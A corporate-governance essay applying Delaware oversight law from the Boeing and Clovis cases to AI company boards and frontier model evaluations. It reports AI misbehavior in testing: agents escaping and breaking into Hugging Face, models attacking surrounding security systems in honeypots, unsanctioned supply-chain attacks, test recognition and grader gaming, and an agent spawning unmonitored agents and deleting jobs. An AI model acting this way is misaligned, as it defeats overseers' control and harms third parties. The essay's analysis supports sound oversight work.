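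The first case concerned the two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Before the crashes, employees' safety complaints went to an internal review board that had no link to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the board, then assured it the plane was safe. The directors held an optional call 25 days after the crash. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they formally resolved to delay any investigation of their own.

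In 2021 Zurn let the claim proceed on both of *Stone*'s grounds. The board had no system for monitoring airplane safety, and it had ignored a red flag, the first crash. The directors' emails helped show that they knew what was missing. After the second crash, one director, Arthur Collins, recalled that board meetings at the medical device company Medtronic used to begin with product quality and safety, before any discussion of money. The case ended in a settlement that paid Boeing $237.5 million and required the board to set up a safety committee.

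The second case concerned the door-plug blowout of January 2024. By then the board worked quite differently:

| | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door-plug blowout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Airplane safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
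| Regular safety reports from managers | None | Several kinds |
| Employees' safety complaints | Stopped below the board | Regular updates on the reporting program |
| Directors' first meeting after the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Committee met within a day |
| Ruling | Claims survived | Claims dismissed |

The 2026 opinion by Zurn describes what the directors received in unusual detail:

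| Report | Who received it | How often | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial Airplanes update | Full board | Every meeting, at least every two months | Safety and quality risks tied to production |
| Global Aerospace Safety Update | Full board | Twice a year | Safety initiatives |
| Risk register report | Safety committee | At committee meetings | Measured risks, such as debris left in aircraft, and efforts to fix them |
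| In-service safety report | Safety committee | At committee meetings | Recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response |
| Safety management report | Safety committee | At committee meetings | Progress of the safety program, including employees' reports |
| Special attention report | Safety committee | At committee meetings | Matters needing the committee's attention, such as repairs to earlier defects |
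| Compliance risk report | Audit committee | Every year | Main legal compliance risks and plans to reduce them |

Boeing also aimed to tell the board or the safety committee about significant safety incidents and regulatory actions within 24 hours of learning about them, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. Its ordinary meetings were slightly less frequent than that, because at least three of the meetings took place in the week after the blowout.

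Despite all this reporting, the door came off the plane. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody put the bolts back or recorded their removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later listed 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules. Zurn still dismissed every claim, because directors who try to set up and attend to a reasonable reporting system have met their basic duty.

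The comparison is imperfect because the blowout caused only minor injuries, to eight people, and because after the reforms the stockholders could no longer argue that the board had no reporting system. They had to rely entirely on red flags. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, acknowledge such differences but still read the ruling's tone as a return to the days when Caremark claims almost never survived. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) presents the ruling more as a practical guide for boards that take oversight seriously. Both are law firm memoranda written for the kind of client that would be a defendant in these cases.

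Neither memorandum mentions an appeal, but Debevoise published its memorandum on August 31, when the plaintiffs still had time to file one. Anyone relying on the ruling should therefore check the Delaware Supreme Court's docket. Zurn had recently joined that court and returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

### When a warning becomes a red flag

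The stockholders in the second case filled 95 pages with reports that the directors had received over three years, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn thought their argument risked turning the depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." She also quoted the directors' lawyers, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." If courts accepted the stockholders' theory, a board could protect itself by asking for fewer reports.

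Her test for a red flag comes down to four questions:

1. Did the warning actually reach the directors?
2. Did it point to a violation of the law or to some other serious harm ahead, as opposed to an ordinary business risk?
3. Was the need to act so clear that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty?
4. Was the problem similar enough to the one that later caused the harm?

Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, the stockholders must show that the directors ignored the warning in bad faith. A late or failed response is not enough to prove that.

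Boeing's reports failed the test for different reasons. The directors knew that the workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, but Zurn considered this a business risk. They knew about debris in aircraft and poor tool control, but neither had contributed to the blowout. They also knew that workers were still wrongly certifying production steps as complete, and that two years of effort had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." This knowledge was the stockholders' best evidence of continuing violations. But Zurn found that the same reports described new training, new tools and a search for causes, and gave the directors no reason to think they had to step in.

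Her treatment of removal records is harder to accept. The FAA requires a record whenever workers remove a part, and missing records figured prominently in the door-plug accident. The board knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the stockholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, so the letters did not count as red flags. On this reasoning, directors are safer with a report that mentions only that the regulator has written to the company than with one that also explains why. The first of *Stone*'s grounds offers some protection, since a board that deliberately kept its reports vague would not be making a good-faith effort to inform itself. But deliberate vagueness is difficult to prove, and nobody seems to have alleged it against Boeing.

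The first 737 MAX crash easily meets the test, because the directors could not have missed it. The FAA quickly issued an emergency order, and the directors saw a newspaper article reporting that Boeing had withheld information about the flight software. The second crash had the same cause as the first.

### OpenAI's escaped agents as a test case

The same four questions can be applied to the escape of OpenAI's test models in the summer of 2026, which ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. This example assumes that OpenAI later releases another highly capable agent and something goes wrong.

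On June 27, OpenAI's responders advised that the evaluation behind the suspicious activity did not need to stop. If the directors never heard about the activity, it can't have been a red flag for them. The fact that it went unreported could still be evidence that the board's reporting system was inadequate, as the unreported listeria tests were at Blue Bell. If the directors heard about both the activity and the responders' advice, the activity was probably no more than what Zurn called a yellow flag, because staff had looked into the problem and said it was under control.

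The server crash on July 4 is an ordinary business problem on its own, but a director who knew it was the second incident in eight days would have had good reason to ask questions. Courts may differ on whether to consider such warnings together. Yim and colleagues point out that in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025) the Court of Chancery accepted that a series of weaker warnings could together be a red flag, while the 2026 Boeing ruling mostly considered warnings one subject at a time.

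The break-in at Hugging Face is much closer to the first 737 MAX crash. OpenAI announced it publicly on July 21, so its directors could hardly claim not to know. The break-in affected another company's computers, and laws against computer crime generally forbid unauthorized access. It is unsettled whether a developer breaks those laws when its model does something nobody intended, but the incident was serious enough to be a warning of major harm to the company even if OpenAI broke no law.

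Whether the July break-in counts as a red flag for the later release depends mainly on what goes wrong after that release. The resemblance is strong if the new agent gets past a customer's restrictions and attacks a third party. It is weaker if the model carries out a criminal's instruction to attack a hospital, because that would be a failure of the safeguards against misuse, while the July failure was one of containment. A court that found tool control too remote from missing bolts might well find the break-in too remote from the hospital attack. The break-in would be irrelevant if the model gave someone dangerous medical advice.

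The break-in was probably not a red flag for directors of other AI companies, because it was evidence of a problem at OpenAI and not at their companies.

A red flag does not oblige a board to stop the next release. The law presumes that directors respond to warnings in good faith, and a reasonable response could be as simple as asking what failed, what the company changed, and whether anyone tested the change on the new model, then having the answers recorded in the minutes. The directors would probably not be liable even if the fix later failed. Directors who put off every question until outside investigators had finished, while letting the release go ahead, would repeat the mistake Boeing's board made in February 2019.

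A board that copies Boeing's arrangements could learn of an incident too late. Only 24 days passed between the first alert and OpenAI's announcement, so the entire sequence could have fallen between meetings of a committee that meets every six weeks. Boeing's practice of reporting incidents within 24 hours would be more useful, if the company counts escapes during testing as incidents and doesn't wait until an outsider is harmed. Delaware law does not require either practice.

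### Whether a board gains by not voting

A board that leaves release decisions to its chief executive avoids claims that its directors voted carelessly. This protects directors less than they might expect, because the usual charter exemption already spares them from paying damages for careless votes. Stockholders can still collect damages for a breach of the duty of oversight, which the board owes whether or not it votes on releases.

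A board that informs itself may also be better off voting on a release. In the second Boeing case, stockholders challenged the directors' approval of production targets that they alleged the factories could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and deferred to the board. Managers had shown the directors which risks to the schedule were serious, and had postponed targets when production fell behind. Directors who approve a launch date on similar information, and postpone it when tests go badly, could expect much the same deference, so not voting clearly benefits only a board that would have voted without informing itself.

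A board also makes a decision when it delegates one. In August 2011, Boeing's board approved the development of the 737 MAX and gave the chief executive full authority to set its final specifications without further board approval. According to three people who were there, no director asked whether larger engines would affect safety. Stockholders could in principle challenge a delegation like this as uninformed. An AI company's board might make a similar choice by adopting a safety framework that gives the chief executive the final say on releases, and it should know what kinds of model the chief executive will be approving. A challenge would be difficult, though, if the board had delegated years earlier, when the company's models were much less dangerous.

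A board that avoids voting on a release so that it won't know about it takes a greater risk. The hardest thing to prove in an oversight case is that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and an email saying "better if this doesn't come to us" would be strong evidence that they did. Few directors would write such an email, so this argument may deter only careless ones.

The chief executive who makes the decision also owes duties to the company, but stockholders may have trouble enforcing them because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally controls it. In both Boeing cases, Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers because the stockholders had not shown that the directors were unable to decide for themselves whether to sue. A board can therefore leave a release to the chief executive, escape liability for the result, and then decide whether the company sues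 the chief executive.

Allen defended this leniency. He argued that if judges held directors personally liable whenever a decision looked unreasonable afterward, directors would avoid worthwhile risks and investors would lose out. He also thought that nobody could run a large modern company if its directors had to know every detail of its work. These are good reasons for letting boards delegate most product decisions. They are less persuasive for the few releases each year that could cause a disaster, since a board could hear about those in detail without trying to run the company. A scheduled vote also sets a date by which managers must show directors the test results, which a general duty to oversee does not.

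## Evaluation results a board should see

Testers produce far more results on a frontier model than directors can usefully read. A board can use Delaware's definition of a material fact to choose among them. For each result, a director can ask whether a much worse one would have led the board to delay the model, restrict access or demand stronger safeguards. This question excludes most benchmark scores and leaves results about dangerous abilities, the model's own tendencies, the strength of its safeguards and the security of its weights. No court appears to have applied it to AI tests.

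### Dangerous abilities

To find out whether a model could help cause serious harm, testers give it a task that an attacker would have to complete and check whether it succeeds. The task may be as small as exploiting one known software flaw or as large as taking over a simulated company network (a "cyber range"). In biology, testers can't let a model make a pathogen, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems, and those scores are less direct evidence of danger.

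Passing a capability test is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim a test was designed to check and the evidence that the result is valid. It also separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well safeguards hold. A model that refuses to attack a network because of its safeguards may still be able to attack it.

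Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on several sets of cyber tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench requires complete attacks, in which the model has to plan and recover from its mistakes. A director can't do much with these figures without knowing which threshold they bear on. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework, even though neither model solved an elite challenge. Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't reliably show which challenges are difficult for the model.

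Directors also need to know how many times the testers ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. By a standard statistical calculation, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative here, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model.

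How hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities matters as much as how many runs they do. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some older models had fifteen runs at 10 million tokens but only five at 100 million. The estimate was therefore least certain at the largest budget, and a single average would hide this.

Finally, the board should know what wasn't tested. For example, a model that fails at a task on its own might still be very useful to a skilled criminal who helps it through the difficult steps, and a test without a human attacker can't measure that.

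### Deception and other tendencies

A model can have a dangerous ability and never use it, or use it when nobody asked. Testers study how a model tends to behave by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. One common method is the honeypot, a tempting but forbidden shortcut that testers plant.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built honeypots from the hardest tasks in the evaluation those agents had been running, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a separate test, where an automated reviewer blocked an action the model tried to take, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

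On September 28 AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A director who saw only the results above would wrongly conclude that Astra was better behaved in every respect. Both findings can be true, because the tests give the model different opportunities to misbehave. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's praise for Astra's respect for task boundaries with independent tests in which the model exceeded its permitted scope.

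Zero is a particularly easy score to overread. If a model behaves well in every one of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

| Tests without misbehavior | Highest rate the result leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

OpenAI's post gives Astra's honeypot result as zero but does not give the number of tests. If real tasks resemble the tests, even a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 incidents in a million tasks. Directors should ask how many tests the staff ran and which situations they left out. They should also ask managers to name, before testing starts, the rate that would stop a release, because it is too easy to decide afterward that whatever the model did was acceptable.

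### Safeguards

Developers use layers of safeguards to keep people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers to detect abuse, and watch for suspicious accounts. Testers try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model do what it should refuse.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the 8.5% doesn't account for the classifiers and account monitoring that an attacker would also have to get past.

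A board needs to know how often and how quickly determined attackers get past all the layers of safeguards together. It should also hear separately about any universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every harmful request. A universal jailbreak matters more than the average refusal rate because criminals can share it. Weeks of failed attacks make it less likely that one exists but can't rule it out, so directors need to know how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

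When OpenAI published these figures on September 1, its internal testers were still running a new round of attacks, and it promised more detail in the system card. Directors deciding at that point would have needed to know which results were final and where the safeguards applied. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents that broke in were running in an internal test without those safeguards.

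Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model's safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate for these models. Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient requires a judgment about overall risk, which directors can't make from a score alone.

### Security of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards. To assess this risk, testers examine the company rather than the model. They try to break into the company's systems, check which employees can access the weights, and measure how fast data can leave the machines that store them.

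A limit on outgoing data is easy to express as a number. If the weights fill two terabytes and the storage system sends out at most one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 83 days to copy them over the network, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data as part of its stronger security measures in May 2025.

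If hired attackers fail to reach the model's weights, the company has learned only that this team, with its particular skills and starting access, failed in the time it had. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest engineer might still succeed. Directors should therefore ask which type of attacker the company has promised in its framework to stop, and whether the test covered cloud suppliers, contractors and the copies of the weights that researchers use.

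Companies publish little about these tests, with good reason, since the details would help thieves. Directors can't wait for the system card to learn about them, and companies can share findings with the board that they keep from the public. Directors should also ask when the last test was done, because an assessment from early 2026 does not cover attackers who use models released that autumn.

### How a good result can mislead

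Developers keep training and adjusting a model while others test it, so the released version may be more capable than the tested one. AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step attack, and it finished in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the first version (reported by the news site Yellow in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). With so few runs, two equally capable versions would differ by that much about a third of the time. The later version also solved an industrial control system range in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had solved it.

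The same model weights can produce different results in different configurations. OpenAI's published exploit scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue program, not the access ordinary users get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received both the final version and a "railfree" one, which makes it easier to distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards allow. A board packet should identify the version and configuration behind each important result and describe what the company has changed since.

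Short tests can understate what a model can do. In AISI's tests of OpenAI's models on its hardest network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. Testers who ended every run after 36 hours would have recorded more than half of those successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, but half its runs used about 73 million tokens or more, so a test limited to ten million tokens would have missed much of its ability.

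A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight changes its behavior. Other joint work found that during one kind of training, models can increasingly favor what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. This is a serious problem for tests of tendencies, because a model that recognizes a honeypot (a staged opportunity to misbehave) and leaves it alone gets the same score as a model that would never misbehave.

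OpenAI's post on Astra does not address whether the model recognized the honeypots, although the same tests did catch one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a result of 56%. A director should ask whether testers checked the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, and whether monitoring of real internal use agrees with the test results. Recognition is less of a worry when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as taking over a network, because it can't fake that success.

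### Astra's Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days. On September 1 it confirmed the rating. A model qualifies as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

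1. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The evidence OpenAI published was mostly about the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen answers during training (contamination), so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this set, Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The security vendor Penligent warns that the perfect score does not mean Astra can break into every real system,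 and suggests that the two newly found flaws matter more.

Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. This is impressive evidence of ability, but whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment, and Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which a director should probably welcome. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

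AISI's December results are relevant to the second condition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network built with no deliberate route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate systems for managing corporate, administrative and research accounts, and its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each computer and a dedicated machine for administrators.

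Each model started on an attacker's computer connected to the network, with no password for the company's accounts. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research division's main administrator account.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | n/a | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
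| Median cost | n/a | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so the result does not show that the model always succeeds. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance.

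Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' main password protections was off for technical reasons. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network and skip the first stage of the intended attack.

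The network was also unusual in being small and using no cloud services, which most organizations depend on. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' results. The test is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for an attacker. It does support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models, as AISI says, because the models had to work out new techniques against the hardened interior even after a head start from the router.

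A board would need about this much of it:

In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took over a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help and at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the model skip the first stage, so the test does not show that it could do the same to a well-defended real company. Criminals could gain this ability by getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, and AISI tested neither. Directors should therefore review the latest results on safeguards and weight security before the company widens access.

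AISI published its findings after both Astra models were already public, so a board could use the findings only to reconsider access to the models. The board's initial release decision had to rest on what the company and its other testers already knew.

### Clovis and results that break the agreed rules

A score also depends on what the testers agree to count. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behavior. Delaware's closest precedent on such counting rules is a case about a cancer drug.

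Clovis Oncology had no products on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung cancer drug called rociletinib. Clovis tested the drug under a common set of rules for measuring how many patients' tumors shrank. According to the complaint, a tumor counted as shrunken under these rules only if a second scan confirmed it. Clovis's managers also counted unconfirmed responses and told investors that about 60% of patients had responded. When the company published the confirmed figure in November 2015, it was as low as 28–34%. The stock immediately fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion in market value.

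The directors' own papers had shown the problem. One slide marked Roci's response rate "Unconfirmed." Another compared Roci with a rival drug but counted unconfirmed responses only for Roci. In December 2014 a report warned that the rate would fall below 60% and might fall below 50%. Every director nevertheless signed a prospectus in July 2015 that claimed 60%, and the company raised more than $316 million from the offering.

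In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) allowed the oversight claim to proceed although Clovis had a reporting system and the board discussed the clinical trial in detail at every meeting. He did so because the complaint described directors who saw clear warnings and ignored them, "with hands on their ears to muffle the alarms." Slights thought the board's slides should at least have prompted questions. He also refused, at that stage, to let the directors rely on managers' assurances under section 141(e), because the board's own papers contradicted those assurances and the directors knew the company was racing a competitor.

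As in the Boeing cases, the ruling came before any trial and rests on the stockholders' allegations. The directors disputed what the trial rules required, and argued that federal regulators had accepted unconfirmed responses in interim results. Slights also warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that poor oversight caused the loss, since Roci may not have worked. The case concerned oversight and did not address how much test data directors need for an informed decision.

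The Clovis case is still a useful warning about footnotes. Suppose an AI company's framework counts a safeguard test as complete only after outside attackers have had two weeks with the final model. The board packet reports a pass, with a footnote that the attackers had four days with an earlier version. If the company then tells the public that the model passed, directors who read the footnote and asked nothing would be in much the same position as Clovis's board. Directors who are machine-learning experts would be in a worse one, because Vice Chancellor Slights inferred partly from the Clovis directors' expertise that they understood what "unconfirmed" meant.

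The comparison is limited because Clovis had agreed its rules with a regulator that could refuse to approve the drug, whereas AI companies largely write their own test rules and can change them. Unless a law requires a company to follow its rules, a judge may see a departure from them as an ordinary business decision. A board can partly make up for this by approving the main counting rules before testing begins. Managers would then have to explain any change to the directors before presenting the new score.

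### Outside testers at OpenAI

Outside testers can catch rule violations that a company's own staff miss or excuse, but only if they have enough access and can report freely. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account. A director should ask whether the company removed anything before publication.

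In November OpenAI began a pilot that places outside researchers inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work concerns alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

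Both organizations plan to publish what they find. Apollo Research also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it was unable to examine. OpenAI keeps some control over timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is no reason to keep the finding from directors in the meantime.

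Apollo Research's access is "scoped," meaning limited to agreed subjects and systems. In September, Sam Altman had promised broader, "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but considers the four organizations credible and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. That seems fair, since six people who can watch training as it happens may discover things that no outsider could learn from testing a finished model, even if their access is limited.

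Outside testing can also create risks. AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behavior during a routine AISI cyber test, and has since changed its security. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees to outside tests that involve internet access or weaker safeguards, including when testers must stop and whom they must notify. A board that wants realistic tests of dangerous models should ask about these precautions as well as the scores.

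*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for assessors to escalate concerns. Even quarterly reports could arrive too late for a particular model. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a model could be rated and released within Apollo Research's four months. Directors who want the assessors' view before they vote will have to ask for interim findings, preferably directly from the assessors.

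## Risk reports and the choice between releasing, limiting and waiting

To decide what to do with a model, directors need to know who might misuse it, what would stop them, how much damage they could do, and what people would gain from a release. A risk report brings these together in one written argument. A test score alone isn't enough, because it can support different decisions. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network in all twelve of its attempts. That result could be a reason to give the model to fifty vetted security teams, so that they find weaknesses before criminals do, or equally a reason to keep it from everyone else.

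### What a risk report contains

The most detailed public template appears to be section 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The company promises to cover the following:

| Part | What Anthropic promises to describe | What a director can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
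| Threat models | Which dangers it examined, and how it chose them | Whether it left out an important one |
| Evidence | Test results and other evidence on each model's abilities and behavior | Whether the tests fit the dangers |
| Safeguards | The protections in place and how well they work | Whether anyone has tried to defeat them |
| Residual risk | The risk left after safeguards, for each threat and overall | How much danger the company is accepting |
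| Benefits | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and why | Who gains, and who bears the risk |
| Plans | How it will keep watching and reducing the risks | Who is responsible, and by when |
| Past decisions | Changes in its safeguards since the last report, and models it put to internal use in between | Whether the last report was accurate |

A threat model is a specific way in which a model could cause harm. One of Anthropic's involves someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who uses a model to make a known biological weapon. With that person in mind, testers can check whether the model really helps at the difficult steps. Without the threat model, a high score on a biology exam would be hard to interpret. The safeguards team can also estimate how often such a person would get past the filters. The company must then weigh the residual risk against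 the benefits.

The template has two gaps that matter to a board. First, it does not require Anthropic to state what evidence would change its conclusion. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that anyone who calls a system safe should also state what would show it to be unsafe. In a board packet, that could be one sentence, such as "We would withdraw this recommendation if outside testers found a universal jailbreak before launch." Second, the template does not require a comparison between releasing a model and the alternatives, such as limiting the release or waiting.

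The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations, perhaps because Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a cyberattack that closed ten hospitals would be material to a Delaware board even if it didn't destabilize any global system, so directors who read only the Risk Report could miss the danger most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

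Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For other releases, directors may need to ask for a short argument about the risks of the model being released.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5, then its strongest released model, and an unreleased one called Model 2. The report addresses three threats. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*,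 which quotes the document at length, Anthropic considers the risk from automating AI research low, though it is less confident of this than before, and the risk from biological and chemical weapons low but not negligible.

Anthropic states its uncertainty in several ways. In the misalignment section it grades each step of the argument, so that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" while the company is only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if it exists. It also lists four ways in which it could be wrong:

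1. Models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.
2. Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
3. Models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.
4. Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, and be both harder to find and more harmful than expected.

The claim that most deserves a board's time is that a model cannot hide what it is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if models could do this.

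Anthropic puts the chance that any one well-resourced group attempts a novel biological weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. It treats an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the ranges gives exactly those two figures if there are ten such groups, so the estimate depends heavily on the number of groups, which is easy to overlook. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. Giving a 400-fold range is more honest than giving a single figure, and directors can see which assumption to challenge.

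The verbal ratings are harder to use because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low," "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. He would lean toward "medium" for misalignment, but without a scale nobody can show that either rating is wrong. A board could ask managers to give a probability range for each word and to say how much a rating must change before the company acts differently.

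Anthropic admits to several failures in its own process. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* identifies one in the weapons section as the most serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from contractors giving feedback on the models, because a label marked that traffic as internal. About 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic published its February report during those eleven months, and in August it raised the February rating for this threat from very low to low.

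Mowshowitz describes other failures that Anthropic disclosed:

- During the training of several models, the grading system could see some of their private reasoning. This affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. It may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence about what the model is doing.
- A bug trained an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave as well as to report misbehavior. Anthropic restarted the training from before the error.
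- An employee's agent started other agents, without monitoring, in a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The company noticed when the agent deleted other people's jobs.
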